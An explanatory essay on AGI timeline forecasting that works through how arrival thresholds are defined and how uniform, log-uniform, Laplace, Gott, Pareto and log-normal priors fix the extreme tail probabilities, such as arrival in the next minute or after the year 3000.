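# Bounding a probability distribution over the arrival of AGI, and what its extreme tails show about the prior

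## What it means to give probabilities to an arrival date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Companies, governments and individuals now make plans that depend on when it arrives. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, spreading a total probability of one over every date on which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does.

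A probability distribution over AGI's arrival date must assign a probability to every period in its range, including the next minute and the centuries after 3000. Nearly everyone finds both absurd as answers to when AGI will arrive. Either probability may be tiny or even zero, though zero is a stronger claim than it looks. In practice, few forecasters choose these probabilities directly. They draw a curve that seems right for the next few decades, and that curve determines the probability of arrival in the next minute or after 3000. An endpoint test consists of working out what a distribution implies about an extreme date and judging whether one can believe it.

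### Which event

An arrival date here means the date on which some system first meets a stated AGI threshold, whether or not anyone notices. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, above all for the probabilities of early dates.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as any computer program, or collection of programs, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money than a human would cost. Both conditions put AGI's arrival later than a looser reading might suggest. Read strictly, "as well as any human" means matching the best person at each task. The cost condition excludes a system that can do everything a person can but costs ten times as much, until its price falls.

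*AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue that Habryka arranged, uses a threshold based on jobs. Three forecasters estimated the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The median was 4 years away for Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), 13 for Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy) and 40 for Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch). Because all three were answering the same question, the tenfold gap reflects a disagreement about the world rather than about vocabulary. The threshold concerns only what AI would be able to do, so it could be met before employers had replaced anyone. But 99% is a high bar, and the date depends on the last few per cent of jobs that AI becomes able to do, whichever those are.

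The same three people also gave distributions for the year in which humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. Even if energy use doubled every year, which is far faster than it has ever grown, a thousandfold rise would take ten years. A forecaster can therefore give the remote-jobs threshold a real chance of being reached within two years, and the energy threshold almost none, without being inconsistent.

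Other forecasts concern transformative AI, which is defined by its impact, such as changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did or doubling the rate of scientific progress. Impact usually lags behind ability, which makes early dates less likely. But transformative AI could also arrive before AGI, if systems that still fail at some human tasks transform the economy. So a median for transformative AI and a median for AGI are not directly comparable, even when they come from the same person.

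Under the lowest thresholds for AGI, the arrival date may already have passed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether this model qualifies. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. The benchmark results it collects do not settle whether AGI has arrived. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar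 environments, it scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The organisers warn against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

Researchers divide along similar lines. For the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The three are partly talking about different things. Agüera y Arcas is describing breadth, which the early language models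 had without human-level skill. Bach is concerned with how efficiently a machine learns, which a definition based on task performance leaves out. Goertzel's objection does count against Astra being AGI under the definition used here, if there are creative tasks that people can do and Astra cannot.

A forecast thus assumes that AGI has not yet arrived, and some well-informed people reject that assumption. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that some existing system already meets her threshold, and a 20% chance that one will by the end of 2030 if none does now. She can report the 20% and state the assumption, or include her doubt and report 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 32%. The examples below state the assumption.

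### Existence and recognition

The date on which a system exists can differ from the date on which people recognise it as AGI, and an outsider who judges only released models will date its arrival too late. Fried notes that OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing, so the model existed before the public could examine it. The AGI Society also points to OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof.

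Recognition may also be slow because nobody has the job of announcing AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by *The New Stack* in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggests that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Without such a trigger, people may not agree on an arrival date until years afterwards, if they ever do.

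The arrival date defined above is when AGI first exists, but bets and prediction markets have to pay out on some kind of recognition. If people never mistook a lesser system for AGI, the probability that AGI exists by a given date would always be at least as high as the probability that people have recognised it by then. Because they can make that mistake, the probability of recognition could be higher.

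### Reading a distribution

The probabilities in such a forecast are degrees of belief. Davidson states that his are reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and the same is true of those held by the invented forecaster in the table below. She is writing at the start of 2027 and assumes that AGI has not yet arrived. For now, she is also certain that it will arrive one day. She spreads the probability evenly over the years within each period up to 3000. The last column is used in a later step.

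| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability by its end | Survival probability at its end | Cumulative probability with 10% on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 2041–2060 | 25% | 75% | 25% | 67.5% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| 2101–3000 | 8% | 98% | 2% | 88.2% |
| After 3000 | 2% | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 90% |

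The cumulative probability for a date is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. It never falls as the date moves later. The survival probability is the probability that AGI has still not arrived by that date, so the two add up to one. This forecaster's survival probability for the year 3000, the probability of "not before the year 3000", is about 2%.

A percentile is the date before which a given share of the probability falls. Her 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2040, so she thinks arrival is equally likely before and after that date. Her 10th percentile is the end of 2028, because she gives 5% to each of the first four years, and her 90th is the end of 2100. The period between those two dates is her 80% interval. She gives a 10% chance to arrival before it and a 10% chance to arrival after it. The tails are the very early and very late ends of the distribution.

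The hazard rate is the chance of arrival per unit of time, given that AGI has not arrived yet. For a given year, it is that year's probability divided by the survival probability at the start of the year. For 2027 this gives 5% divided by 100%, or 5%. For 2030 the year's probability is again 5%, but the survival probability has fallen to 85%, so the hazard is 5.9%. In 2041 it is 1.25% divided by 50%, or 2.5%, and in 2101 it is about 0.09%. The hazard rises slightly and then falls much further. Someone still waiting in 2101 would therefore think arrival in the coming year very unlikely, although the forecaster of 2027 was sure that AGI would come eventually.

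Forecasters put most of the thought behind their published forecasts into the middle of the curve. Habryka warned that the graphs from the 2023 dialogue were "very rough" and especially unreliable in the left and right tails. It would be a mistake to treat the chance such a graph shows for AGI in the next week, or after 3000, as the forecaster's considered opinion.

### The probability of "never"

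Certainty that AGI will arrive one day is hard to defend, because AGI might be impossible, civilisation might collapse first, or people might decide permanently not to build it. None of these outcomes has an arrival date, so the distribution needs a separate probability for "never". Davidson put an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible in his central case and 20% in the case that gave his lowest estimates. Those figures cover only impossibility, so anyone who takes the other two possibilities seriously has to add probability for them.

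Suppose the forecaster in the table moves 10% to "never" and shrinks everything else in proportion. The probabilities she gives to dates now sum to 90%, as the last column shows. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2040 is only 45%, and the median moves to the middle of 2045. The 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because her cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it at any date. The 85th percentile still exists and falls in the year 2600.

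The mean is the least useful summary. To compute an average waiting time, one multiplies each possible wait by its probability and adds up the results. "Never" is an infinite wait, so any forecaster who gives it even a 0.001% chance has an infinite mean. Remote dates can distort the mean even without "never". In the original table, if the 2% after 3000 all sat in the year 10,000, it alone would add about 160 years to the average. The median would not change, because it depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away that probability is. Forecasters can still give an average for the cases in which AGI does arrive, provided they say so, although that average may also be infinite if the tail is heavy enough.

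No observation can directly establish that AGI will never arrive. People in the year 3000 could see that it had not arrived yet, but not whether it would arrive later. This forecaster gives an 11.8% probability that AGI will not have arrived by then, made up of 10 percentage points for "never" and 1.8 for later dates. Published forecasts often combine these two possibilities. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, and the other 80% covers both later arrival and no arrival at all.

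### Prior, evidence and posterior

A prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the step between them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

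The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds.

If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster's probability that AGI will never arrive rises from 10% to 12.2%. The prior odds of "never" are 1 to 9. Reaching the end of 2030 without AGI is certain if "never" is true and, according to the table, has a probability of 80% if it is false. The Bayes factor is therefore 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and the odds become 1.25 to 9, which is a probability of 12.2%. Removing the 18% assigned to 2027–2030 and rescaling the remaining 82% gives the same result, since 10 ÷ 82 is 12.2%. Four years without AGI is weak evidence for "never" because the forecaster had assigned most of the probability of arrival to later years.

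The same arithmetic applies to rival forecasting rules. Davidson gives an example where one rule gave a 50% probability of no AGI by 2020 and another gave 25%. If the two rules started at even odds, the absence of AGI by 2020 shifts the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the first.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" describe where a distribution falls in a sequence of updates. Davidson offered his distribution as a prior for others to update, but noted that it was technically also a posterior because it already accounted for the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020. Similarly, a forecaster in 2027 who starts from the fact that AGI has not yet arrived has already updated once.

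### Bounds without an end date

A "latest date" for AGI can be either a percentile bound or a hard cut-off. A percentile bound is a date with a stated small probability beyond it. In the first version of the table, the 90th percentile is the end of 2100, so there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives later. A hard cut-off is a date with zero probability beyond it. A forecaster who sets one at the end of 2100 treats arrival in 2101 as impossible, and by Bayes' rule no evidence could change that, because zero odds multiplied by any finite number are still zero. The same distinction applies to the earliest date. A 5th percentile two years away leaves a 5% chance that AGI arrives sooner, whereas a cut-off there leaves none.

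A distribution over arrival dates does not need a cut-off year, because probabilities spread over endless future years can still add up to one. A distribution is proper if its total, counting "never", is exactly one. An improper prior is a weighting whose total is infinite, so its weights are not probabilities. Giving every future year the same positive weight produces an improper prior, because any positive weight, however small, adds up to infinity over endless years, while a weight of zero adds up to zero. This is one reason why pleading ignorance does not by itself yield a distribution.

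But the weights need not be equal. One forecaster might put half the probability on the first decade, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and go on halving. The total is exactly one, and no decade gets zero. The chance that AGI arrives after the year 3000 is then about one in 10<sup>29</sup>. Another forecaster might put a half on the first decade, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third, and in general 1/(n × (n + 1)) on the nth. These weights also continue forever and add up to exactly one, but they shrink so slowly that the chance of arrival after 3000 is about 1%, and the mean is infinite even with no probability on "never". A distribution over arrival dates can therefore be proper without an end date. The requirement that it sum to one allows the probability of arrival after 3000 to be anything from zero to one. These two forecasters agree about the first decade, but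 their probabilities for arrival after 3000 differ by a factor of about 10<sup>27</sup>.

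## Starting from a prior that claims ignorance

A forecaster who distrusts her own opinions about remote dates might let a formal rule choose the distribution. An uninformative prior is a starting distribution chosen by such a rule to express ignorance. Statisticians have proposed several rules, and each spreads weight evenly over a different quantity: the date of arrival, the logarithm of the wait, the chance of success in a year of research, or the rate at which AGI might arrive. Unless another date is given, the calculations below start at the beginning of 2027 and assume that AGI has not arrived by then.

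### Equal weights over dates

The simplest prior gives every future year the same probability. Over endless years that prior is improper, so the forecaster has to choose a cutoff. If she stops after 10,000 years, each century gets 1%, including the next one, and 90% of the probability falls after the year 3000. If she stops after 1,000 years, the next century gets 10% and the time after 3000 gets only 2.6%. Neither calculation uses any information about AI. The probability of arrival in the next century is 100 divided by the length of the range in years, so it shrinks towards zero as the range grows.

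A uniform distribution also expresses a strong opinion about scale. With a range of 10,000 years, the forecaster is 90% sure that the wait will exceed 1,000 years. Someone who does not know whether to think in days, decades or millennia might prefer to give the same probability to every tenfold increase in the wait. That is a log-uniform distribution. It needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because neither zero nor infinity has a finite logarithm. The probability that the wait lies between a and b is

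ln(b ÷ a) ÷ ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the limits are one minute and 1,000 years, the upper limit is about 526 million minutes, and the natural logarithm of that number is 20.1. A day has 1,440 minutes, with a logarithm of 7.3, so the first day gets 7.3 ÷ 20.1, or 36% of the probability. A year has about 526,000 minutes, with a logarithm of 13.2, so the first year gets 66%.

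The forecast depends on the endpoints, which are arbitrary. If the forecaster moves the lower limit to one second, the first day gets 47% and the first year 71%. If she keeps the lower limit at one minute and raises the upper limit to a million years, the first year gets 49%. There is no obvious reason to prefer a minute to a second as the shortest possible wait for AGI, yet the choice moves the first day's share by 11 percentage points. Nearly all the probability moves into the first instant as the lower limit approaches zero, and into the remote future as the upper limit grows without bound.

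Someone who claims to know nothing about when AGI will arrive could choose either distribution, but the two give very different probabilities for the near future. The uniform distribution over 10,000 years gives AGI a 0.01% chance of arriving in the next year, while the log-uniform distribution with limits of one minute and 1,000 years gives it a 66% chance.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Researchers have been trying to build AGI for decades without success. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the field can turn the number of years without success into a probability using the classic rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) quotes its most notorious application. Laplace took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. Because the sun had risen on all of them, he put the odds that it would rise the next day at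 1,826,214 to one.

To derive the rule, suppose that each trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that p is unknown. Laplace expressed ignorance by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that N trials all fail is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(N + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance that N + 1 trials all fail is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails, given that N have failed already:

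(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(N + 2). With S successes in N trials, the same method gives (S + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real trial. Statisticians call these imaginary results virtual observations.

Davidson applied the rule to AGI with calendar years as trials. He started the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of the field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success in the next year was 1/66, and the chance of another 16 failures was 65/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

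Davidson regards that 20% as too high because of what the rule implies about 1956. A forecaster using it at the start of the field would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Anyone who knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have rejected those numbers. Under Laplace's rule, only past failure lowers the forecast, so the early optimism never fully disappears and still raises the forecast for 2036. His own method replaces the 50% with a much lower figure based on comparable projects.

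The forecast for the first decade also depends on the length of a trial, although a year is an arbitrary choice and changing it adds no information about AI. With two-year trials, the decade contains five trials and the chance that all five fail is 1/6, so AGI has an 83% chance of arriving. With monthly trials, there are 120 and the chance of arrival rises to 99%. This chance approaches 100% as trials get shorter, because the rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether it lasts a year, a month or a minute.

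The choice of trial length is a serious problem for the prior of 1956, but it matters much less for the posterior of 2027. After seventy years without AGI, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 11.1% if a trial lasts a decade, 12.3% if it lasts a year and 12.5% if it lasts a month.

The uniform distribution over p also has alternatives. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and 1. It is equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, but 82% in the first ten, because fewer virtual observations make each real failure count for more. After 70 failures, the Jeffreys prior gives the next year a 0.7% chance, half of what Laplace's rule gives. The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, has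 no virtual observations, so the probability of success equals the fraction of successes so far, which for AGI is zero.

Philosophers noticed another consequence of Laplace's rule when they tried to use it to justify general laws. If the first m of n trials have all turned out alike, the chance that all n will do so is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Zabell describes how C. D. Broad drew attention to this in 1918. However many black ravens one has seen, the probability that all ravens are black is small if most are still unseen. For AGI, the corresponding general law is that every year of research fails. Its probability approaches zero as the number of years n grows, so a forecaster who adopts Laplace's rule rules out the possibility that AGI never arrives, without having considered it.

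### A prior that does not depend on the unit of time

The dependence on trial length comes from dividing time into trials, and a hazard rate makes this division unnecessary. Suppose AGI has a constant but unknown hazard rate of λ per year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then e<sup>−λt</sup>, and the forecaster needs a prior over λ.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, look for a prior that does not change when the forecaster changes her unit of time. Suppose she measures hazard rates per year, while an equally ignorant colleague measures them per month. Neither has any information that the other lacks, so both should write down the same function f as their prior density. But a rate of 12 per year is also a rate of 1 per month, so their priors have to agree about the same physical possibilities. This requires 12 × f(12λ) = f(λ) for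 every λ. The same must hold for any other change of unit, so for every positive number c,

c × f(cλ) = f(λ).

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1) ÷ c. The prior density must therefore be proportional to 1/λ.

This argument is an example of a general method that the physicist E. T. Jaynes developed. The method requires the prior to stay the same under every change of description that turns the problem into an equivalent one. BIPM (1980), a report from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, goes through Jaynes's analysis for event rates and for the chance of success in a trial. In both cases the method yields a single prior, and neither is the constant density that people often take to represent ignorance. For the chance of success, it yields the Haldane prior rather than Laplace's.

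A density proportional to 1/λ gives the same weight to every tenfold range of rates, so rates between 0.001 and 0.01 per year get as much weight as rates between 0.1 and 1. There are infinitely many such ranges in both directions, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is improper. It is in effect a log-uniform distribution with no endpoints, over rates instead of waiting times.

Forecasters can sometimes use an improper prior all the same, because evidence may reduce the infinite total to a finite one. Here the evidence is that T years have passed without AGI. If the hazard rate is λ, this had a probability of e<sup>−λT</sup>. Multiplying the prior by that probability gives a posterior weight proportional to

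e<sup>−λT</sup> ÷ λ.

With T at 70 years, the evidence all but rules out high rates. At a rate of one per year, for example, the chance of 70 years without AGI would be about 4 in 10<sup>31</sup>. But at one per 7,000 years that chance is 99%, and at one per 70,000 years it is 99.9%, so these low rates keep almost all of their prior weight. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds about the same amount of weight, and there are infinitely many steps, so the total is infinite and the posterior, like the prior, is improper.

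If the forecaster ignores all rates below one per 10,000 years, the probability of AGI in the next 70 years is 15.6%. Lowering this cut-off to one per million years reduces the probability to 7.7%, and lowering it to one per billion years reduces it to 4.4%. Without any cut-off, the probability would be zero for every period, however long.

A single success would have solved the problem. Each success multiplies the weight by λ, and one factor of λ cancels the 1/λ that causes the infinite total. For events that have occurred S times in T years, Sevilla and Erdil derive a simple formula for the chance of no further occurrence in the next t years:

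(1 + t/T)<sup>−S</sup>.

This works well for earthquakes in a region that has had several. For an event that has never happened, S is zero and the formula gives zero probability that it will happen in any future period, which they call absurd.

### Sevilla and Erdil's repair

For events with no successes so far, they recommend a different formula:

survival probability = 1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

They reach it in two ways. One is to apply Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials. If the past T years contain N trials, the next t years contain N × t/T, and the chance that all of these fail is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 1 + N × t/T). As N grows, this approaches 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). Shorter trials push the forecast for the first decade towards certainty, but the forecast after a given period of failure converges to this limit. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years.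 If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Ten one-year trials give 11/21, and the repaired rule gives 1/2.

The other derivation uses a very restricted version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to patterns that a short computer program can produce. This version allows only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, and it gives each a weight of roughly 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least (t/T) × N more zeros is again 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). Every program eventually prints a one, so this derivation also assumes that success will eventually come. Sevilla and Erdil point out that every rule of succession makes the same assumption.

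The repaired formula, (1 + t/T)<sup>−1</sup>, is the one for a single success, although none has occurred. Sevilla and Erdil openly describe this as adding a virtual success, which amounts to replacing the prior 1/λ with a constant weight on all rates. Rates between 1 and 2 per year then start with a thousand times as much weight as rates between 0.001 and 0.002, a considerable bias towards early arrival. After 70 years of failure, the posterior gives only a 6.8% probability that the hazard rate is below one per thousand years. Such low rates are improbable because of the virtual success, not because of anything observed in the 70 years. Sevilla and Erdil accept that the rule makes low rates artificially unlikely and warn against using it where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

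Applied to AGI with T at 70 years, the rule gives the following results:

- There are about 36.8 million minutes in 70 years, so the probability of arrival in the next minute is about 1 in 37 million.
- The probability for the next year is 1/71, or 1.4%.
- The median wait is 70 years, which puts the median date at the end of 2096.
- From the start of 2027 to the end of 3000 is 974 years, so the probability of arrival after the year 3000 is 70 ÷ 1,044, or 6.7%.

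The median wait always equals the time already spent on research, so each year without AGI moves the median date two years later. A forecaster using the rule in 1957, after one year of research, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If AGI has still not arrived at the start of 2097, a forecaster using the same rule will give a median wait of 140 years.

The starting date matters for the same reason. Davidson also considered a start in 2000, on the view that earlier failures reveal little about the present. With T at 27 years, the probability for the next year rises to 3.6%, the median wait falls to 27 years, and the probability of arrival after 3000 falls to 2.7%. Choosing a start takes knowledge of AI, because the forecaster has to decide which period of research resembles the one ahead, and no formal rule settles that.

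A commenter in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online discussion in which participants posted their distributions, noticed that forecasts of this type give the next few seconds more probability than any later period of the same length. Under the repaired rule, the probability per year is T ÷ (T + t)², which is highest now and falls from then on. The commenter thought this put too much probability on the next few years, since people have information that makes such early dates less likely.

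At the other end, Sevilla and Erdil caution against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the period ahead. The 6.7% probability of arrival after 3000 is based on a 70-year record and a period of 974 years, nearly 14 times as long, so by their standard it deserves little trust.

### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without hazard rates or trials. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer and derived, with 95% confidence, a total lifetime for the human species of between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

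The same reasoning applies to the search for AGI, which has a beginning and, if it succeeds, an end. If the forecaster observes the search at a random moment between the two, the fraction of it that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have passed, the remaining wait exceeds t years exactly when that fraction is below T ÷ (T + t). The probability of this is also T ÷ (T + t), or 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). The fraction has a 95% chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40, which puts the remaining wait between T/39 and 39 × T years. For AGI, this interval is 1.8 to 2,730 years.

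Gott's method has a respectable record. *How to Predict Everything* reports that he applied it in 1993 to the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York, including off-Broadway productions. Thirty-six had closed by the time of writing, all within their 95% intervals, and the rest were still inside theirs. He also made predictions for the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. In *Space Longevity*, Gott gives a success rate of 94.55% for those predictions, with one case still open.

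These results do not transfer easily to AGI. Gott picked a date that had nothing to do with when the shows had opened or the leaders had taken office, so it was close to random. Forecasters, however, write about AGI because AI is advancing quickly. If interest in the question grows as AGI approaches, most forecasts will come from late in the search, and the formula will overestimate the remaining wait. The upper end of each interval is also 1,521 times the lower, so even if every outcome fell within its interval, the formula would not predict any single case precisely.

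The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, formalises Gott's argument and criticises it. Half of all random observers are in the first half of whatever they are observing, but this need not be true of those who learn that exactly 70 years have passed. If most searches of this kind last 80 years, nearly all of these observers are close to the end. The formula also gives a 70-year-old person an even chance of living to 140, which everyone can see is wrong because they know roughly how long people live. When people know less about the total duration, they still need a prior over it before they can infer anything from the 70 years.

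Gott's formula does follow from one particular prior, in which the weight on a total duration of L years is proportional to 1/L. This is the log-uniform distribution again, without endpoints. A random moment in a search of L years has a chance proportional to 1/L of falling in year 70. The product is 1/L², and summing these weights over every L above 70 gives a finite total and exactly Gott's formula. If the forecaster drops the random moment and uses only the fact that the search has lasted more than 70 years, the weights stay at 1/L and their total is infinite. The 1/λ prior failed in the same way, and assuming a random moment fixes the problem just as the virtual success did. Sevilla and Erdil remark on the equivalence in a footnote. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence for either, since both add the same factor to a prior that gives no probabilities without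 it.

### The Pareto distribution

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) brought several of these arguments together in *Predicting AGI*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI. They proposed a Pareto distribution, in which the survival probability is (1 + t/T)<sup>−α</sup> for some positive number α. When α is 1, this is the repaired Laplace rule.

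They wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained, rather than when AGI would arrive. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced the work, quotes them comparing this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway instead of when it takes off. This avoids a weakness of the simple rules, which only count years. A forecaster who can see that AI is not yet taxiing has a good reason to doubt that it will take off tomorrow, but such a rule ignores that reason. Davidson makes the same point about colonising Mars. Nobody has begun the visible preparations, so he would apply such a rule to the first clear signs of colonisation instead of colonisation itself.

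Their case for the Pareto distribution rests partly on dimensional analysis. For someone who knows only how long the search has lasted, T is the only quantity with units of time, so the chance of waiting another t years can depend only on the ratio t/T. Let g(a) be the chance that a search that has lasted T years goes on to last at least a × T in total. To reach six times its current length, a search must first double its length and then triple the result, so g(6) must equal g(2) × g(3). The same holds for any two factors of at least 1, and the only smooth functions that satisfy this rule are powers, so g(a) = a<sup>−α</sup>. They add an argument from stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds independent quantities, and another from Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate.

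An AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography gives a 20% chance that taxiing starts between 40 and 90 years after 2013, and a 13% chance that it starts within 30 years. With α at 1 and 57 years of research since 1956, the Pareto distribution also gives 20% for the first period, but it gives 34% for the second. A figure of 13% would require about 200 years of past research, so it is probably an error or comes from some other calculation.

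The conclusion that MIRI quotes does not depend on these figures. Fallenstein and Mennen argue that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to concentrate on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. With α at 1 and a median of 57 years, the Pareto distribution gives a 15% chance of taxiing within ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 1%.

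Dimensional analysis doesn't determine α. Davidson found by simulation that α corresponds to the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule with very short trials has an α of 1, and the Jeffreys prior has an α of 1/2. The 1/λ prior is the limit as α goes to zero. The table shows the results of four values of α for AGI after 70 years without success.

| α, or virtual successes | Arrival in the next minute | Arrival in the next year | Median wait | Arrival after 3000, or never |
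|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 0 | None | 100% |
| ½ | 1 in 74 million | 0.7% | 210 years | 26% |
| 1 | 1 in 37 million | 1.4% | 70 years | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 18 million | 2.8% | 29 years | 0.45% |

All four priors give the same answers whether the forecaster counts in years or in months. Sevilla and Erdil's requirement singled out the first row because they asked for the density itself to stay the same when the unit changes. But multiplying an improper prior by a constant doesn't change the posterior. If the forecaster allows for that, every prior proportional to a power of λ qualifies, and requiring ignorance no longer determines α. Between the second row and the fourth, the probability of arrival in the next year changes by a factor of 4, and the probability of arrival after 3000 by a factor of nearly 60.

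## Choosing a curve, and whether to cut it off

Most forecasters start from a median or an 80% interval instead of a formal rule, so they need a curve to give probabilities for all other dates. Statisticians have families of curves for waiting times, and each family follows from an assumption about how the wait ends.

To compare the families, suppose every curve has a median of 10 years, counted from the start of 2027. The end of the year 3000 is 974 years after that date, and a minute is about 1.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> years.

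### The process behind each family

The exponential distribution describes a wait with a constant, known hazard rate λ. The survival probability is e<sup>−λt</sup>, so a median of 10 years requires λ to be ln 2 ÷ 10, or 0.0693 per year. A minute is 1.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> years, so the chance of arrival in the next minute is 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The survival probability halves every ten years, so the chance of arrival after the year 3000 is 2<sup>−97.4</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. The distribution is memoryless, so if AGI has not arrived by 2037, the forecaster's median remaining wait will still be ten years. The distribution suits radioactive atoms, whose hazard rates physicists have measured, better than a research project that nobody has completed before.

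A log-normal distribution arises when the wait is the product of many independent factors. The computing power that AGI needs, the pace of spending and the efficiency of algorithms might each multiply the wait by some uncertain amount. The logarithm of the wait is then the sum of the logarithms of these factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The median does not set the width of the curve, so the forecaster also has to choose an interval. Suppose her 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 years, a factor of five on each side of the 10-year median. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 5 ÷ 1.28, or 1.26. On the logarithmic scale, a wait of one minute is 15.5 below the median, or 12.3 standard deviations, and the chance of a wait that short is 3.4 × 10<sup>−35</sup>.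 The year 3000 is ln 97.4, or 4.58, above the median, which is 3.65 standard deviations, and the chance of a later arrival is 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

The Pareto curve from the previous section, which assumes a constant but unknown hazard rate, is also called the Lomax distribution. When α is 1, its median wait is T, so T has to be 10 years here. The chance of arrival in the next minute is then 1.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ÷ 10, or 1.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and the chance of arrival after 3000 is 10 ÷ 984, or 1.0%. The late tail is heavy because a long wait is evidence of a low hazard rate.

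| Curve with a median of 10 years | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 20 years | Arrival in the next minute | Arrival after 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 29% | 75% | 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| Log-normal (80% interval 2 to 50 years) | 29% | 71% | 3.4 × 10<sup>−35</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Lomax (α = 1) | 33% | 67% | 1.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−2</sup> |

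A forecaster who looked only at the next 5 and 20 years could accept any of these curves. But the highest and lowest probabilities they give for arrival in the next minute differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>27</sup>, and so do those for arrival after the year 3000. Nobody has evidence about AGI that could justify such a difference. A tail probability taken from a fitted curve may therefore reflect the choice of formula rather than the forecaster's beliefs.

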